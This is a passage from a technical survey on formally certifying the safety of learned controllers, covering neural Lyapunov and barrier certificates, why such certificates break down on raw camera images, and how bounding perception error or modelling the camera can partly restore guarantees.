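Going from two variables to four made verification about 20,000 times slower, whereas a grid with 100 points per axis would grow by a factor of 10,000. This is not a general growth rate, because the systems and their certified regions also differ in other ways. The systems run in continuous time, so the condition multiplies the slope of v by the state's rate of change, and linear functions bound such products poorly.

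For the six-variable quadrotor, the verifier checked only the thin band where v lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. If v decreases everywhere in this band, no continuous path can cross it outwards. This proves that the set inside is forward invariant, but not that the quadrotor returns to its goal.

### Tested is not verified

The same paper shows that tests with simulated trajectories can miss failures. When the researchers skipped the training stage that removes counterexamples, the cart-pole controllers still passed every such test, but none passed the adversarial search or the formal check. For the twelve-variable quadrotor, all of the more than one million trajectories reached the goal, but long adversarial searches often still found states where v did not fall.

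Both findings can be true because a trajectory can reach the goal even if v rises briefly on the way. The controller may therefore be good even though its Lyapunov function does not prove it.

Training can make a certificate easier to verify. Li and colleagues report that a planar quadrotor's certificate was five times faster to verify when they trained the network directly on the verifier's bounds instead of on counterexamples. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds the proof into training, so that a barrier function is valid as soon as training converges. However, training may not converge. With a simple network, it converged for a linear system with four variables but not for a benchmark with exponential dynamics, even after 10,000 rounds.

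A verified certificate still depends on the model of the dynamics. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) included Lyapunov functions for a planar quadrotor, but replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A proof for this network does not apply to the real dynamics unless someone also bounds the difference between the two.

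### The largest systems so far

For general nonlinear systems, certificates have so far reached about a dozen state variables. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) gives a range of six to twelve for neural Lyapunov functions with exact verification. These counts do not measure the size of the verified region, which can be small. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), the state space for a planar quadrotor extends only 0.4 metres to either side and 0.3 metres up and down.

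Larger systems become manageable if they have a structure that the proof can use. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) proves contraction over a region for a quadrotor with ten state variables. Contraction roughly means that nearby trajectories move closer together. The proof splits each region along only two of the ten axes, both of them angles, with ten intervals on each. This gives 100 pieces, compared with 10¹⁰ if it had split all ten axes the same way. Contraction alone does not keep the system inside the region, and some simulated trajectories left it before the controller brought them back.

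*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. The method relies on monotonicity, meaning that increasing any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. In a monotone traffic model, for example, more cars on one road now never leads to fewer cars on any road later. The worst case in a box of states is therefore the corner where every variable is highest, so a single simulated step from that corner covers the whole box. Under further assumptions about how the boxes divide up the space, the number of simulated steps grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

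The method also requires that if a state is a failure, every state with higher values is one too. Traffic jams meet this condition, but a pendulum that can fall to either side does not, because a lean of −60° may be a failure while the higher value 0° is upright. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, so the restriction is less severe than it first appears. But their records come from systems that suit the method, so they do not show that it can certify a robot with thousands of state variables.

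Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also use a simulator instead of explicit equations. Their algorithm simulates various actions and uses the results to construct a barrier function and correct the agent's actions, so the agent does not have to collect this information on the real machine. They prove that the system reaches the safe set in finite time and then stays there. In Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid, their agents had no violations and earned about 95% as much reward as leading safe-learning methods. They also report that the algorithm scales well to high-dimensional systems with parallel computing. However, the proof depends on the simulator's accuracy, and because Safety Gym is itself a simulation, the results there do not show what happens when the simulator and the real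 machine differ.

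## Why can the certificate not be computed on the pixels themselves?

The number of pixels does not fully explain why the certificate cannot be computed on images. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, three per pixel, and Alavi and colleagues certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables. That network came with a simulator, a defined failure set and a state that the designer could read directly, none of which come with a camera image. Certificates for pendulums and quadrotors rely on the same three things, along with known smoothness and a safe place to start. Each of these five requirements weakens or fails when an image y replaces the state x.

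### The next image does not follow from this one

A certificate's one-step check uses the dynamics to get the next state x' from the current state x and the action u. An image y usually leaves out part of the state, so the same image and action can lead to different next images. In that case, no function y' = f(y, u) exists to check. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves that a filter using only the image must make the same decision for any two states that look the same. If an action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, the filter is wrong about one of them, and more training cannot fix this.

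Speed is the easiest hidden quantity to recover, because two consecutive images show how far an object has moved. Other quantities may require a longer history. Hogewind and colleagues consider it impractical to base a policy on the full history, so their agent uses a learned summary of it.

Some quantities barely show up in images. In an experiment in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. A filter trained on colour images failed 85% of the time, while one that also received infrared images succeeded in all 20 trials. A simple classifier tested on the colour images had an accuracy of only 63% when averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, where guessing would give 50%. Its overall accuracy was higher, at 87%,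 because most of the images were safe.

In the second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. A camera can show a spill, but no image from before the spill shows what is in the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the image-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

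When the next state is uncertain, a designer can still place a condition on the expected outcome. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023) do this in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, using a barrier-like function of a learned image representation, but they acknowledge that partial observability prevents a formal guarantee. An expected outcome can also look safe even when every possible outcome is a failure. For example, if a ball in a corridor is equally likely to hit the left or right wall, its expected position is in the middle.

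### Nearby images can show distant states

Even if images revealed the whole state, safe learning would still require generalizing from observed images to new ones. Methods that use Lipschitz constants or the usual GP kernels generalize based on the distance between inputs, and the obvious distance between two images is based on the sum of squared differences in brightness over all pixels.

Suppose a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels shows a white ball, 4 by 4 pixels, on a black background, where black is 0 and white is 1. If the ball moves one pixel to the side, four pixels turn black and four turn white, so the squared distance between the two images is 8. Moves of two, three and four pixels give 16, 24 and 32. From four pixels on, the old and new positions no longer overlap, so a move of 40 pixels also gives 32. Brightening the background by 0.1 adds 0.01 for each of its 4,080 pixels,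 or about 41 in total. By this measure, slightly brighter lighting changes the image more than moving the ball across most of it.

Nagaraj, Sankaranarayanan and Baraniuk (2011), in *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds*, describe the same pattern for images with sharp edges in general. The unsquared distance between two images grows with the square root of how far the object has moved, and for a simple shape it stops growing once the shape has moved by its own width. Because a square root is infinitely steep at zero, an idealised image with perfectly sharp edges has no Lipschitz constant with respect to the object's position.

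A safety certificate depends on the reverse relationship, which is how much the safety margin can change when the image changes. Suppose the margin is the ball's distance from the right edge, which ranges from 0 to 40 pixels. If the agent knows the ball's position, the margin's Lipschitz constant is 1, and a margin of 20 certifies every position within 20 pixels. In pixel distance, two images only √32 ≈ 5.66 apart can have margins that differ by 40, so the constant must be at least 40/5.66 ≈ 7.07. An image with a margin of 20 then certifies only images within 20/7.07 ≈ 2.83, which corresponds to moving the ball by one pixel. The same scene with the brighter background is 6.4 away, so it is not certified.

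A GP has the same problem. Given a measured margin of 20, a GP with a bell-shaped kernel and a length-scale of 5.66 predicts a margin of about 12 when the ball is 4 pixels closer to the edge. It predicts the same value, with the same uncertainty, when the ball is touching the edge. A much shorter length-scale would prevent this error, but then the agent would learn almost nothing about one image from another.

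Transport distance measures how far brightness has to travel to turn one image into another. *Applications of No-Collision Transportation Maps in Manifold Learning* (2023) proves that the distance between an image and a shifted copy equals the size of the shift. If a ball moves 40 pixels, the images before and after are therefore 40 apart, so the number of pixels is not the obstacle. But the distance tracks the ball only if the brightness belongs to the ball. If the background is brightened by 0.1, it contains about 96% of the total brightness and dominates the distance. The designer would first have to separate the ball from the background, which is most of the work of measuring its position.

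### Stored images do not fill out a safe set

Sampled safe sets avoid some of these difficulties, but the agent still has to fill the gaps between stored states, either with Rosolia and Borrelli's convex hull or with the distance rule of Thananjeyan and colleagues. In *LS3*, Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue that this is difficult with images because each query takes more computation as the number of stored samples grows, and because both constructions can represent only a limited range of sets.

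The amount of computation is the lesser problem. Measuring the distance to 10,000 stored images of 12,288 numbers each involves about 123 million numbers, compared with 40,000 for the same number of stored states with four variables each. A planner has to repeat this for every plan it considers. A graphics processor can still do that for a moderate collection, but the collection grows with every successful run.

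The limits on representation are more serious. The average of two ball images shows two half-bright balls, not one ball halfway between them. An average is fully white at a pixel only if every image that contributes to it is white there, so no ball image is an average of other ball images. Even if the agent had stored the ball at every position except one, the convex hull would contain only the stored images and blends that the camera never produces, not the missing image.

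The same thing happens with real photographs, though less extremely. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about random points in a high-dimensional ball. A new point almost never falls inside the hull of the earlier ones unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 100, this is about 10¹³ points. In the paper's simulations, the number of points needed also grows exponentially when they lie on a curve described by a single variable, if the curve bends through many dimensions. So even a scene with one moving part can need an enormous number of stored images before a new image falls inside their hull.

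Learned features did not solve the problem either. When Balestriero and colleagues took 30 features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, only about 1% of the test photos fell inside the hull of a million training photos. They point out that neural networks often perform very well outside the hull, so being outside is not a sign of danger, but the argument that a convex hull is safe applies only inside it.

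Accepting every image within a chosen distance fails for a different reason. The distance must be at least 6.4 to recognise the ball scene with the brighter background, but any distance above 5.66 also accepts the ball at every other position, including against the edge.

### "For all images" has no usable meaning

A proof must cover every point in a region, so for images the designer must first define that region. It cannot include every combination of pixel values. Even if each of the 12,288 numbers in an image could take only two values, there would be about 10³⁶⁹⁹ combinations. Almost all of them are noise that no camera would record, and the one-step condition has no meaning for an image that doesn't show a state.

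The region should contain the images the system could encounter, but nobody knows how to define that set. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studied an aircraft that steers along a runway using a wing camera. Its state has two variables, the distance from the centreline and the heading error, and a designer can easily choose a range for each. The controller's input is an 8-by-16 grey image, so to choose a region of images, the designer would have to specify which combinations of 128 pixel values look like a runway. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still found no established method for modelling the range of real images.

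A common substitute is to allow small changes to recorded images. If each pixel in the ball image may change by up to 0.1, the region includes the image with the brighter background but not the one with the ball one pixel further along, because moving the ball changes eight pixels by 1.

Another approach is to replace the camera with a model of it. Katz and colleagues trained a neural network to generate runway images from the two state variables and two extra numbers that allow for other variation, such as the position of the centreline's dashes. The generator and the controller form a function with four inputs, which a verifier can handle. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre for every image the generator can produce. The proof does not cover real images that the generator cannot produce. The training images came from a flight simulator and showed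 only 200 metres of one runway.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the extra inputs. They have no physical meaning, so the designer has to give them wide ranges, which admit images the camera would never take. Removing them made the verifier's bounds 1.9 to 69 times narrower. For a cart-pole, the verifier still left about 8% of the starting states undecided at its time limit, and the vision part caused most of the remaining looseness in the bounds. These proofs, too, apply only to the model of the camera.

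If the designer has a detailed 3D model of the scene, a computer can bound the images directly. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calculates the darkest and brightest value each pixel can take over a continuous range of camera positions and angles. These bounds include every image the model can produce, but they can also include impossible ones. If the ball can be anywhere in a strip 20 pixels long, every pixel in the strip can be black or white, so the bounds also include images with no ball or with five. The bounds do not cover objects missing from the 3D model.

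The camera models and the 3D method define "for all" over a range of physical states or camera positions, so they need the state variables that a pixel-only certificate was meant to avoid.

### No formula for failure and no textbook for pixels

In state space, a failure set is often a single inequality, such as a lean of more than 30°. There is usually no such formula for pixels, so a neural network has to learn from labelled examples which images show a failure. Mootz and colleagues collected 180,000 random actions in a simulated maze. In about 17% of them, the ball hit a wall or block during the action or while braking afterwards. Collecting the same data on a real machine would cause roughly 30,000 collisions, whereas the early safe-learning algorithms were designed to avoid any.

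There are easier ways to get labels. Wilcox and colleagues used earlier runs or failures staged by people under supervision, and Kim and colleagues used an infrared camera to label overheated wax in the colour images. However, a classifier trained on these labels can still be wrong about kinds of failure missing from the examples.

Earlier methods also relied on prior knowledge that the designer lacks for pixels. Textbook mechanics gives an approximate model of how a pendulum's angle and speed change, but not of how the brightness of a single pixel changes. Berkenkamp and colleagues could start with a safe region of 5° around upright. With images, the designer can start with recordings of an upright pendulum, but turning them into a region again requires a meaningful distance between images.

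A Lyapunov function is just as hard to find. One candidate is the difference between the current image and a goal image, which some robots use to steer. *Visual Servoing from Deep Neural Networks* (Bateux, Marchand and colleagues, 2017) reports that this technique works only from starting points close to the goal. One reason is visible in the ball image, where the squared difference is 32 when the ball is 40 pixels from its goal and still 32 when it is 4 pixels away. The difference falls only over the last four pixels, so it can certify starts only within 3 pixels of the goal.

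Lyapunov functions on images are possible in special cases. Suh and Tedrake built one for a robot that pushes chopped carrots into a target area in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Linear Models for Visual Foresight* (2020). The function is the average distance of the carrot pixels from the target, weighted by brightness, so it falls steadily as the pieces move closer. The robot can always lower it by pushing a single piece towards the target. They predicted the result of each push by multiplying the image by a learned matrix, which worked better than neural networks trained on the same amount of data.

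The carrot-pushing task suits the method unusually well. The carrots stop moving when the push ends, so there is no speed that an image would fail to show, unlike with a swinging pendulum. Software removes the background, and the target is a fixed area of the image, but it would shift if the camera were on a moving robot. The argument that the function can always decrease also assumes known image dynamics, while the robot used a learned approximation.

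Known geometry can also make a proof possible. *Convergence of Hybrid Visual Servoing as a Gradient Flow* (Abdul Hafez, 2026) certified regions of attraction for a robot that moves its camera until points on an object appear in the right places in the image. In one setting, the certified regions for pure rotations extended about 14° to 36° from the goal, depending on the arrangement of the points. But the proof covers the six dimensions of the camera's position and orientation, and it uses equations for where each point appears. There are no such equations for raw pixel values in an unknown scene.

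### What perfect compression would leave

Even if a perfect compressor turned every image of the system into a few numbers and lost nothing the image showed, the certificate would not work, so the number of pixels is not the real obstacle. The last column of the table shows how much would still be missing.

| Assumption | In state space | In images | After perfect compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input and action determine the next input | True of the state by definition | Speed, covered objects and contents may be missing | Still missing |
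| Nearby inputs are similarly safe | Lipschitz constant in physical units | Pixel distance says little about danger | True only if the compressor makes distances meaningful |
| The region to check is known | A box, usually with 2 to 12 dimensions | An unknown, tiny part of 12,288 dimensions | Few dimensions, but its boundary is still unknown |
| The failure set is known | Often a simple inequality | A classifier trained on labels | Still needs labels |
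| A rough model is available | Textbook mechanics | None | None, because the numbers have no known physical meaning |
| A Lyapunov candidate is available | Energy or a value function | Only in special cases | Has to be learned |
| An initial safe set is available | A small region around the goal | Separate recorded images | Separate points, until distances are meaningful |
| Stored successes can be extended | Convex hull or nearby states | Blends of images, or a distance that accepts too much | Possible only if averages and distances are meaningful |

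Compression helps when the images contain all the relevant information. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) proves error bounds for learned maps from camera images to positions. The bounds depend on the number of position variables, not the number of pixels, but they require that every position produces a different image and that distances between images are meaningful. In a small simulated task, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares two learned safety policies from 250 starting states that an exact controller could keep safe. The policy that used images stayed safe from 240 of them, and the policy given the true state stayed safe from 246.

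Removing pixels without adding information does not help. The runway image had only 128, and Katz and colleagues still could not define its domain.

Pixel count still matters because real compressors rarely reduce images to the true number of state variables. Wilcox and colleagues compress each image to 32 numbers, and the main world model of Mootz and colleagues uses 192. Certificates for general nonlinear systems have only reached a dozen or so variables, well below both figures. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives a sample requirement that grows exponentially with the dimension. A compressor that returned the physical state, such as the pendulum's angle and speed, would solve more of the problem. If the images contained enough information to recover that state, the designer could again use textbook mechanics, a simple failure limit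 and a known safe region.

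## Can estimating the state from the image restore the guarantee?

If a learned function could estimate a drone's position from a camera image, the designer could again use certificates on the state. The function will make errors, so this approach has three parts: learn a map from image to state, bound its error, and build a controller or filter that stays safe under any error within the bound. Control engineers have long experience with the third part, because every sensor has some error. The bound is harder to get, since it has to hold for every image the system will receive.

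### One wrong reading is enough

Dean and Recht studied a simple version of the problem. The dynamics are linear and known, and the image depends only on the system's pose (its position and, for some vehicles, its orientation). They also assume that each pose gives a distinct image, which they consider reasonable in surroundings with enough visible features. The controller can work out speed from a sequence of positions and the known dynamics, so the image doesn't have to show it. During training, a second, noisier sensor measures the pose and supplies the labels.

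Dean and Recht show with a one-dimensional example that a low average perception error, the usual goal in machine learning, isn't enough to keep a system stable. Their system's state grows by a constant factor at each step unless the controller corrects it. The perception map is exact between −r and r except at a single point, where it returns 0. It also returns 0 everywhere outside that range. A suitable sequence of commands brings the system to the faulty point, where the controller receives the wrong position, and the next command carries the system to the edge of the range. Every reading from then on is 0, so the controller stops correcting the state, which grows without limit.

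The braking system, x' = 1.2x + u with u between −1 and 1, can fail in the same way. Suppose perception is exact everywhere except at x = 4, where it returns 0. The agent moves from 2.5 to 4 with u = 1. The safety filter then receives 0, where every action is safe, and lets the agent apply u = 1 again. The system moves to 5.8, where no amount of braking can keep it safe. The perception error averaged over all positions is zero, because a single point has no width. A real learned map would be wrong over a small region, which a test on randomly chosen images could easily miss.

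### What a bound at every point costs

To get a bound that holds point by point, Dean and Recht use an old statistical method, Nadaraya–Watson regression. It finds the training images within a distance γ of the new image and takes a weighted average of their recorded poses. For any one fixed image, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ γL + (σ/√s) √(log(p²√s/δ)).

L is the Lipschitz constant of the true map from image to pose, σ is the largest possible error in a label, s is the total weight of the nearby training images (roughly their number), and p is the number of pose variables. The first term accounts for the difference between the new pose and its neighbours, and the second accounts for the noise in their labels. If γL is 0.1 metres, σ is 0.5 metres, p is 2 and δ is 0.01, then 100 nearby images give a bound of 0.24 metres and 400 give 0.17 metres.

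A controller sees far more than one image, so Dean and Recht extend the bound to all images from a region at once. The first term is still proportional to γ, but the second is now proportional to T^(−1/4) γ^(−p/4), apart from a logarithmic factor, where T is the number of training images. A smaller γ lowers the first term and raises the second. The best compromise makes both proportional to T^(−1/(p+4)). The cost of using the learned map instead of perfect perception then shrinks in proportion to

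(σ/T)^(1/(p+4)).

This is the simplified form of the result. The full theorem has σ⁴ in place of σ and keeps the logarithmic factor.

Halving the bound takes about 2^(p+4) times as much data, which is 64 times for a camera that moves in a plane (p = 2) and 1,024 times for one that moves and turns freely in space (p = 6). The number of pixels doesn't appear in the bound. The images affect it only through two constants, which measure how fast the image changes with the pose and how fast the pose changes with the image. In the ball example, these constants made pixel distance a poor guide. Dean and Recht acknowledge that L is hard to measure.

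Tests of the method used a driving simulator with colour images of 300 by 400 pixels, or 360,000 numbers each. A drone with a downward-facing camera collected about 2,000 images while flying circles with radii of 35 to 45 metres. It could then follow an oval path with a short radius of 38 metres using the learned map alone. When the short radius was 32 metres, part of the path lay outside the ring where the drone had collected images. The perception errors grew until the drone drifted out of the sampled region, and it did not recover, even though perception briefly worked again.

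A simulated car failed on a path even though the training runs had sampled every position along it well. The camera's view also depends on the car's heading, and the training runs had covered few headings at each position. Using a mapping system that added new images during the drive, the car followed the same path without trouble, but that system has no such error bound.

### Staying close to the training images

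The drone failed because of a feedback loop in which a perception error pushed it towards places where perception was worse. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) had already shown when a controller can prevent such a loop.

They assume that the perception error is at most R₀ at the training states and grows by at most S per unit of distance from the nearest one. The controller has a sensitivity G, the furthest that perception errors of size 1 can push the system off course. If the planned path stays within D of the training states, then

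distance ≤ D + G × error, and error ≤ R₀ + S × distance.

Substituting the first inequality into the second gives

error ≤ (R₀ + SD) / (1 − SG),

provided that SG is below 1 and the system stays close enough to the training states for S to apply. (The paper prints D where this derivation gives SD.) If SG is 1 or more, the argument gives no limit, because each error may cause a larger one.

In the braking system, the bound on the perception error depends strongly on the policy. This example ignores the limit on the brakes and uses R₀ = 0.1, S = 0.5 and D = 0.2. If the policy is u = −1.2 times the estimated state, each error shifts the next state by 1.2 times its size, so G = 1.2 and the perception error is at most 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. With a gentler factor of 0.5, past errors affect the state for longer, which raises G to 1.67 and the bound to 1.2. With a factor of 0.4, G is 2, so SG is 1 and there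 is no bound.

Dean and colleagues also proved that this condition cannot be weakened for one class of systems, even though robust control has a reputation for excessive caution. If SG reaches 1, some error function with slope S makes the system unstable.

In their simulations, the controllers received images of either a blurry white circle on a black background or the view from a car's dashboard. To estimate the state, they used a linear map for the circle, and a convolutional network or a database of reference images for the car. Controllers designed with the condition on SG stayed near the training data over 200 runs, while standard controllers drifted away until perception failed. The network needed about 30,000 training images for a single fixed route. S was estimated as the steepest error growth seen in a second set of images, and turning that estimate into a true upper bound takes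 another smoothness assumption.

### Barrier functions with room for error

Both results so far concern following a path. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) builds the perception error into a safety filter. An ordinary barrier filter uses the true state to limit how fast the barrier function h may fall. The new filter has only an estimate x̂, which is within ε of the true state, so it tightens the limit by a margin.

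In continuous time, the rate of change of h has the form a(x) + b(x)u, and the ordinary condition is a(x) + b(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)) for an increasing function α with α(0) = 0. The measurement-robust condition is

a(x̂) + b(x̂)u − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|) ≥ −α(h(x̂)),

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the Lipschitz constants of a, α(h) and b. The last part of the margin grows with the action, because a filter that is unsure of the state is also unsure what a strong action will do. The theorem guarantees that the true state stays in the safe set if ε is a correct bound and some action always meets the condition. A computer can still find the smallest correction efficiently at every time step.

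The margin is simple to compute but can be large. In the braking system with h(x) = 5 − |x|, the earlier filter allowed h to fall by at most a fifth per step, which at x = 4 required u ≤ −0.6. If the state estimate is 4 but may be off by up to 0.2, checking every state from 3.8 to 4.2 gives u ≤ −0.68. The discrete-time version of the Lipschitz margin adds the largest change in h at the next state (1.2 per unit of x) to the largest change in the required value (0.8 per unit), although the two partly cancel. The resulting margin is (1.2 + 0.8) × 0.2 = 0.4, which tightens the limit from u ≤ −0.6 to u ≤ −1, or full braking.

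Dean and colleagues also work out how much error the method can tolerate. At each state x in the safe set, it is enough that

ε < max{ |b(x)| / (2L₃), (a(x) + α(h(x))) / (2(L₁ + L₂)) }.

The first quantity is large where actions have a strong and predictable effect on h, and the second is large where the system is safe without any action. A designer can use this limit to plan data collection, collecting the most training images where the tolerance is smallest. But the first quantity assumes that actions can be arbitrarily strong. If their effect is the same everywhere, L₃ is 0 and the formula allows any error, since a strong enough action would always compensate. Real motors and brakes have limits, so a designer has to check separately that the required actions are available. When no action meets the condition, the practical filter uses a slack term, as in the work of Cheng and colleagues,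 and the strict guarantee no longer holds.

The filter was tested on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to keep its balance. A regression trained on 800 labelled images estimated the robot's position and tilt from the view of a fixed virtual camera. Starting from the same state, the Segway left the safe set with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside with the robust filter and ε = 0.2. The largest perception error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly more than the theorem allows, so the proof did not cover that run. The Lipschitz constants were only estimates, taken from the steepest slopes between neighbouring points on a grid.

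The theorem also requires the measurement to determine the whole state, including speeds, but a single image cannot reveal speeds. Dean and Recht could recover speed from known linear dynamics, but this filter has no way to do so, and the paper that proposed it leaves state estimators that work over time to future research.

### When several states give the same reading

In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) drop the assumption that every state looks different. They treat the camera and vision software together as a black box that takes the true state and returns a perceived state. They fit a Gaussian process to the difference between the two, with a noise level that can vary with the perceived state. Where several true states produce the same perceived state, the estimated noise is high. For each perceived state, the Gaussian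 process gives an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with 95% probability.

Two neural networks, a controller and a barrier function, then learn to satisfy the barrier condition for every state in the ellipsoid. Where they fail, the algorithm collects more perception data and tries again, up to six times. It therefore concentrates its samples near the edge of the safe set, where precision matters, and accepts rough estimates in the middle. If two very different states give the same reading, more data may not help. The algorithm then returns the troublesome readings so that the designer can improve the sensors.

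Sun and colleagues tried the method on two simple systems with artificial perception errors and on simulated lane keeping with a real lane detector. Each test run started in a state from which the system would leave the safe set within a second without steering. Without the GP, 58%, 85% and 61% of the runs on the three systems ended outside the safe set. The GP lowered these percentages, and adaptive sampling did so with less data.

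The 95% applies to each reading separately, not to a whole run, as Sun and colleagues warn. The two networks also met the barrier condition only at sampled states, with no formal check of the states between them. The tests therefore measure violation rates but do not guarantee safety over a whole run.

*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules and Contraction Theory* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) extends error-bounded perception to nonlinear systems. Its estimator combines the learned readings with a model of the dynamics, so it can recover variables that a single image does not show. A planner then chooses only paths that stay in a trusted region near the training data, even under the worst tracking error. The method was tested in simulation on systems with up to 17 state variables. The bound on perception error holds only inside the trusted region,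 and only with high probability.

### Proofs about a model of the camera

The designer can also keep the vision network unchanged and model the camera with a generative network, as Katz and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft. Verification then requires no separate bound on the perception error.

This has become practical for somewhat harder scenes, but with serious drawbacks. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, study a car that has to stop before it hits an obstacle. The state has two variables, distance and speed. A network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32 image, and the controller receives the true speed. Akinwande et al. divide the starting states into 10,000 cells and try to prove each cell safe or find a crash that starts from it.

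| Camera model | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey images, earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey images, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour images, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Almost all of the undecided colour cells had not yet been analysed when the paper appeared. On the grey images, the new verifier proved 3,867 more cells safe than the earlier one. For about 2,760 of them, it needed only to trace forwards which states the car could reach, with tighter bounds where necessary. For the rest, it also computed backwards which states could lead to a crash and showed that the car could not reach them.

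The proofs are only as reliable as the camera model. On a standard scale of structural similarity, where 1 means identical images, the generator of grey images scored 0.45 on images held out of training. The only benchmark with no undecided cells therefore relies on a generator that reproduces the road poorly. For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues trained a better model, which scored 0.82. Unlike the random inputs of earlier generators, its extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof over a range of inputs covers a known range of conditions.

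Even this model was trained on simulated images, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera. Geng and colleagues address the mismatch differently, by training their camera model partly on whether the controller acts the same on real and generated images, because a small visual difference can affect a controller far more than a large one.

The vision network also has to be simple enough to verify. One network misjudged the distance by an average of 0.17 metres and a much smaller one by 0.38 metres. In roughly ten GPU-hours, the verifier proved 10 cells safe with the larger network and 120 with the smaller one.

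### Proofs for a sample of starting states

In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (AAAI 2026), Ma, Wu and colleagues reduce the computation needed by verifying a random sample of starting states instead of proving every one safe. They verify each sampled state over a fixed number of steps K, and the proof covers every image the generator can produce at each step. They call the guarantee semi-probabilistic because it covers the worst case over appearances but is probabilistic over starting states.

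If a share v of N sampled states passes, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new starting state is safe for K steps is at least

v − √(log(2/δ) / (2N)).

In the 2025 version of the paper, Ma and colleagues used 2,000 states. With δ = 0.01, the subtracted term is about 0.036, so even a perfect score would certify only 96.4% of starts. A sharper formula for the case of no failures would give 99.8%.

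They also train the controller to be easy to verify. They start with a controller that already works well and penalise wide bounds on how far the vehicle could drift from the centre of its lane. They train most often on the starting states that are hardest to verify, and increase K in stages. The resulting controllers earned about as much reward as ordinary learned ones and had higher certified probabilities than controllers from three earlier methods.

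The tests covered a simulated taxiing aircraft, simulated lane keeping and a physical one-tenth-scale model car in a miniature city. For each simulator, the generator learned from 20,000 images labelled with the state. For the model car, the researchers labelled 400 images by hand and adapted the generator from the driving simulator. In the 2025 version, the images were grey and 8 by 16 pixels. The 2026 version adds a simulated drone that avoids obstacles.

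The theorem assumes that for every state and every condition the camera may encounter, the generator can produce an image within ε of the real one. No finite set of photographs can establish this, and Ma and colleagues report no measured value of ε. They say that meeting the assumption in practice depends on having enough data and a flexible enough generator. If the assumption fails, the certified probability applies only to a system whose camera images match the generator's. The proof also covers only K steps, so it does not show that any set is forward invariant. The probability holds only if later runs start from the same distribution as the sample.

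### Objects and light that were not there in training

If a lorry is parked beside the road after a car has collected its training images, the same pose gives a different image. The image is then no longer a function of the pose, so Dean and Recht's error bound does not apply. Rain or dusk has the same effect. The 2019 analysis can handle some changes, such as random pixel noise, if the designer knows how strongly they affect the perception map's output, but the designer does not know this for a new object.

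A designer can treat an expected change as another state variable, as Akinwande and colleagues do with lighting, but each added variable increases the data needed to tighten the guarantee. For a vehicle in a plane, halving Dean and Recht's bound takes 64 times the data. Adding one pedestrian, with two coordinates, raises this to 256 times, and adding a second raises it to 1,024. Designers also cannot add variables for objects they did not think of. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore adds a second stage to the proof, a statistical test of whether the verified model still fits the place where the system is running. The test can detect a mismatch but does not extend the proof to the new scene.

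The methods also take a model of the dynamics as given, whereas the early safe-learning algorithms learn one. Combining the two takes more than adding their error bounds, because the GP of Berkenkamp and colleagues requires the state at which each measurement was taken. With a camera, that state is an estimate, and its error depends on where the system is.

The need for labelled images is the tightest constraint on an agent that explores. The perception bound holds only where training images are dense, so the agent has to collect labelled images in a new area before it can rely on the camera there. Meanwhile, it needs another way to measure its state to stay safe, which motion capture in a laboratory or a simulator can provide. A robot with only a camera cannot enlarge its certified region in this way.

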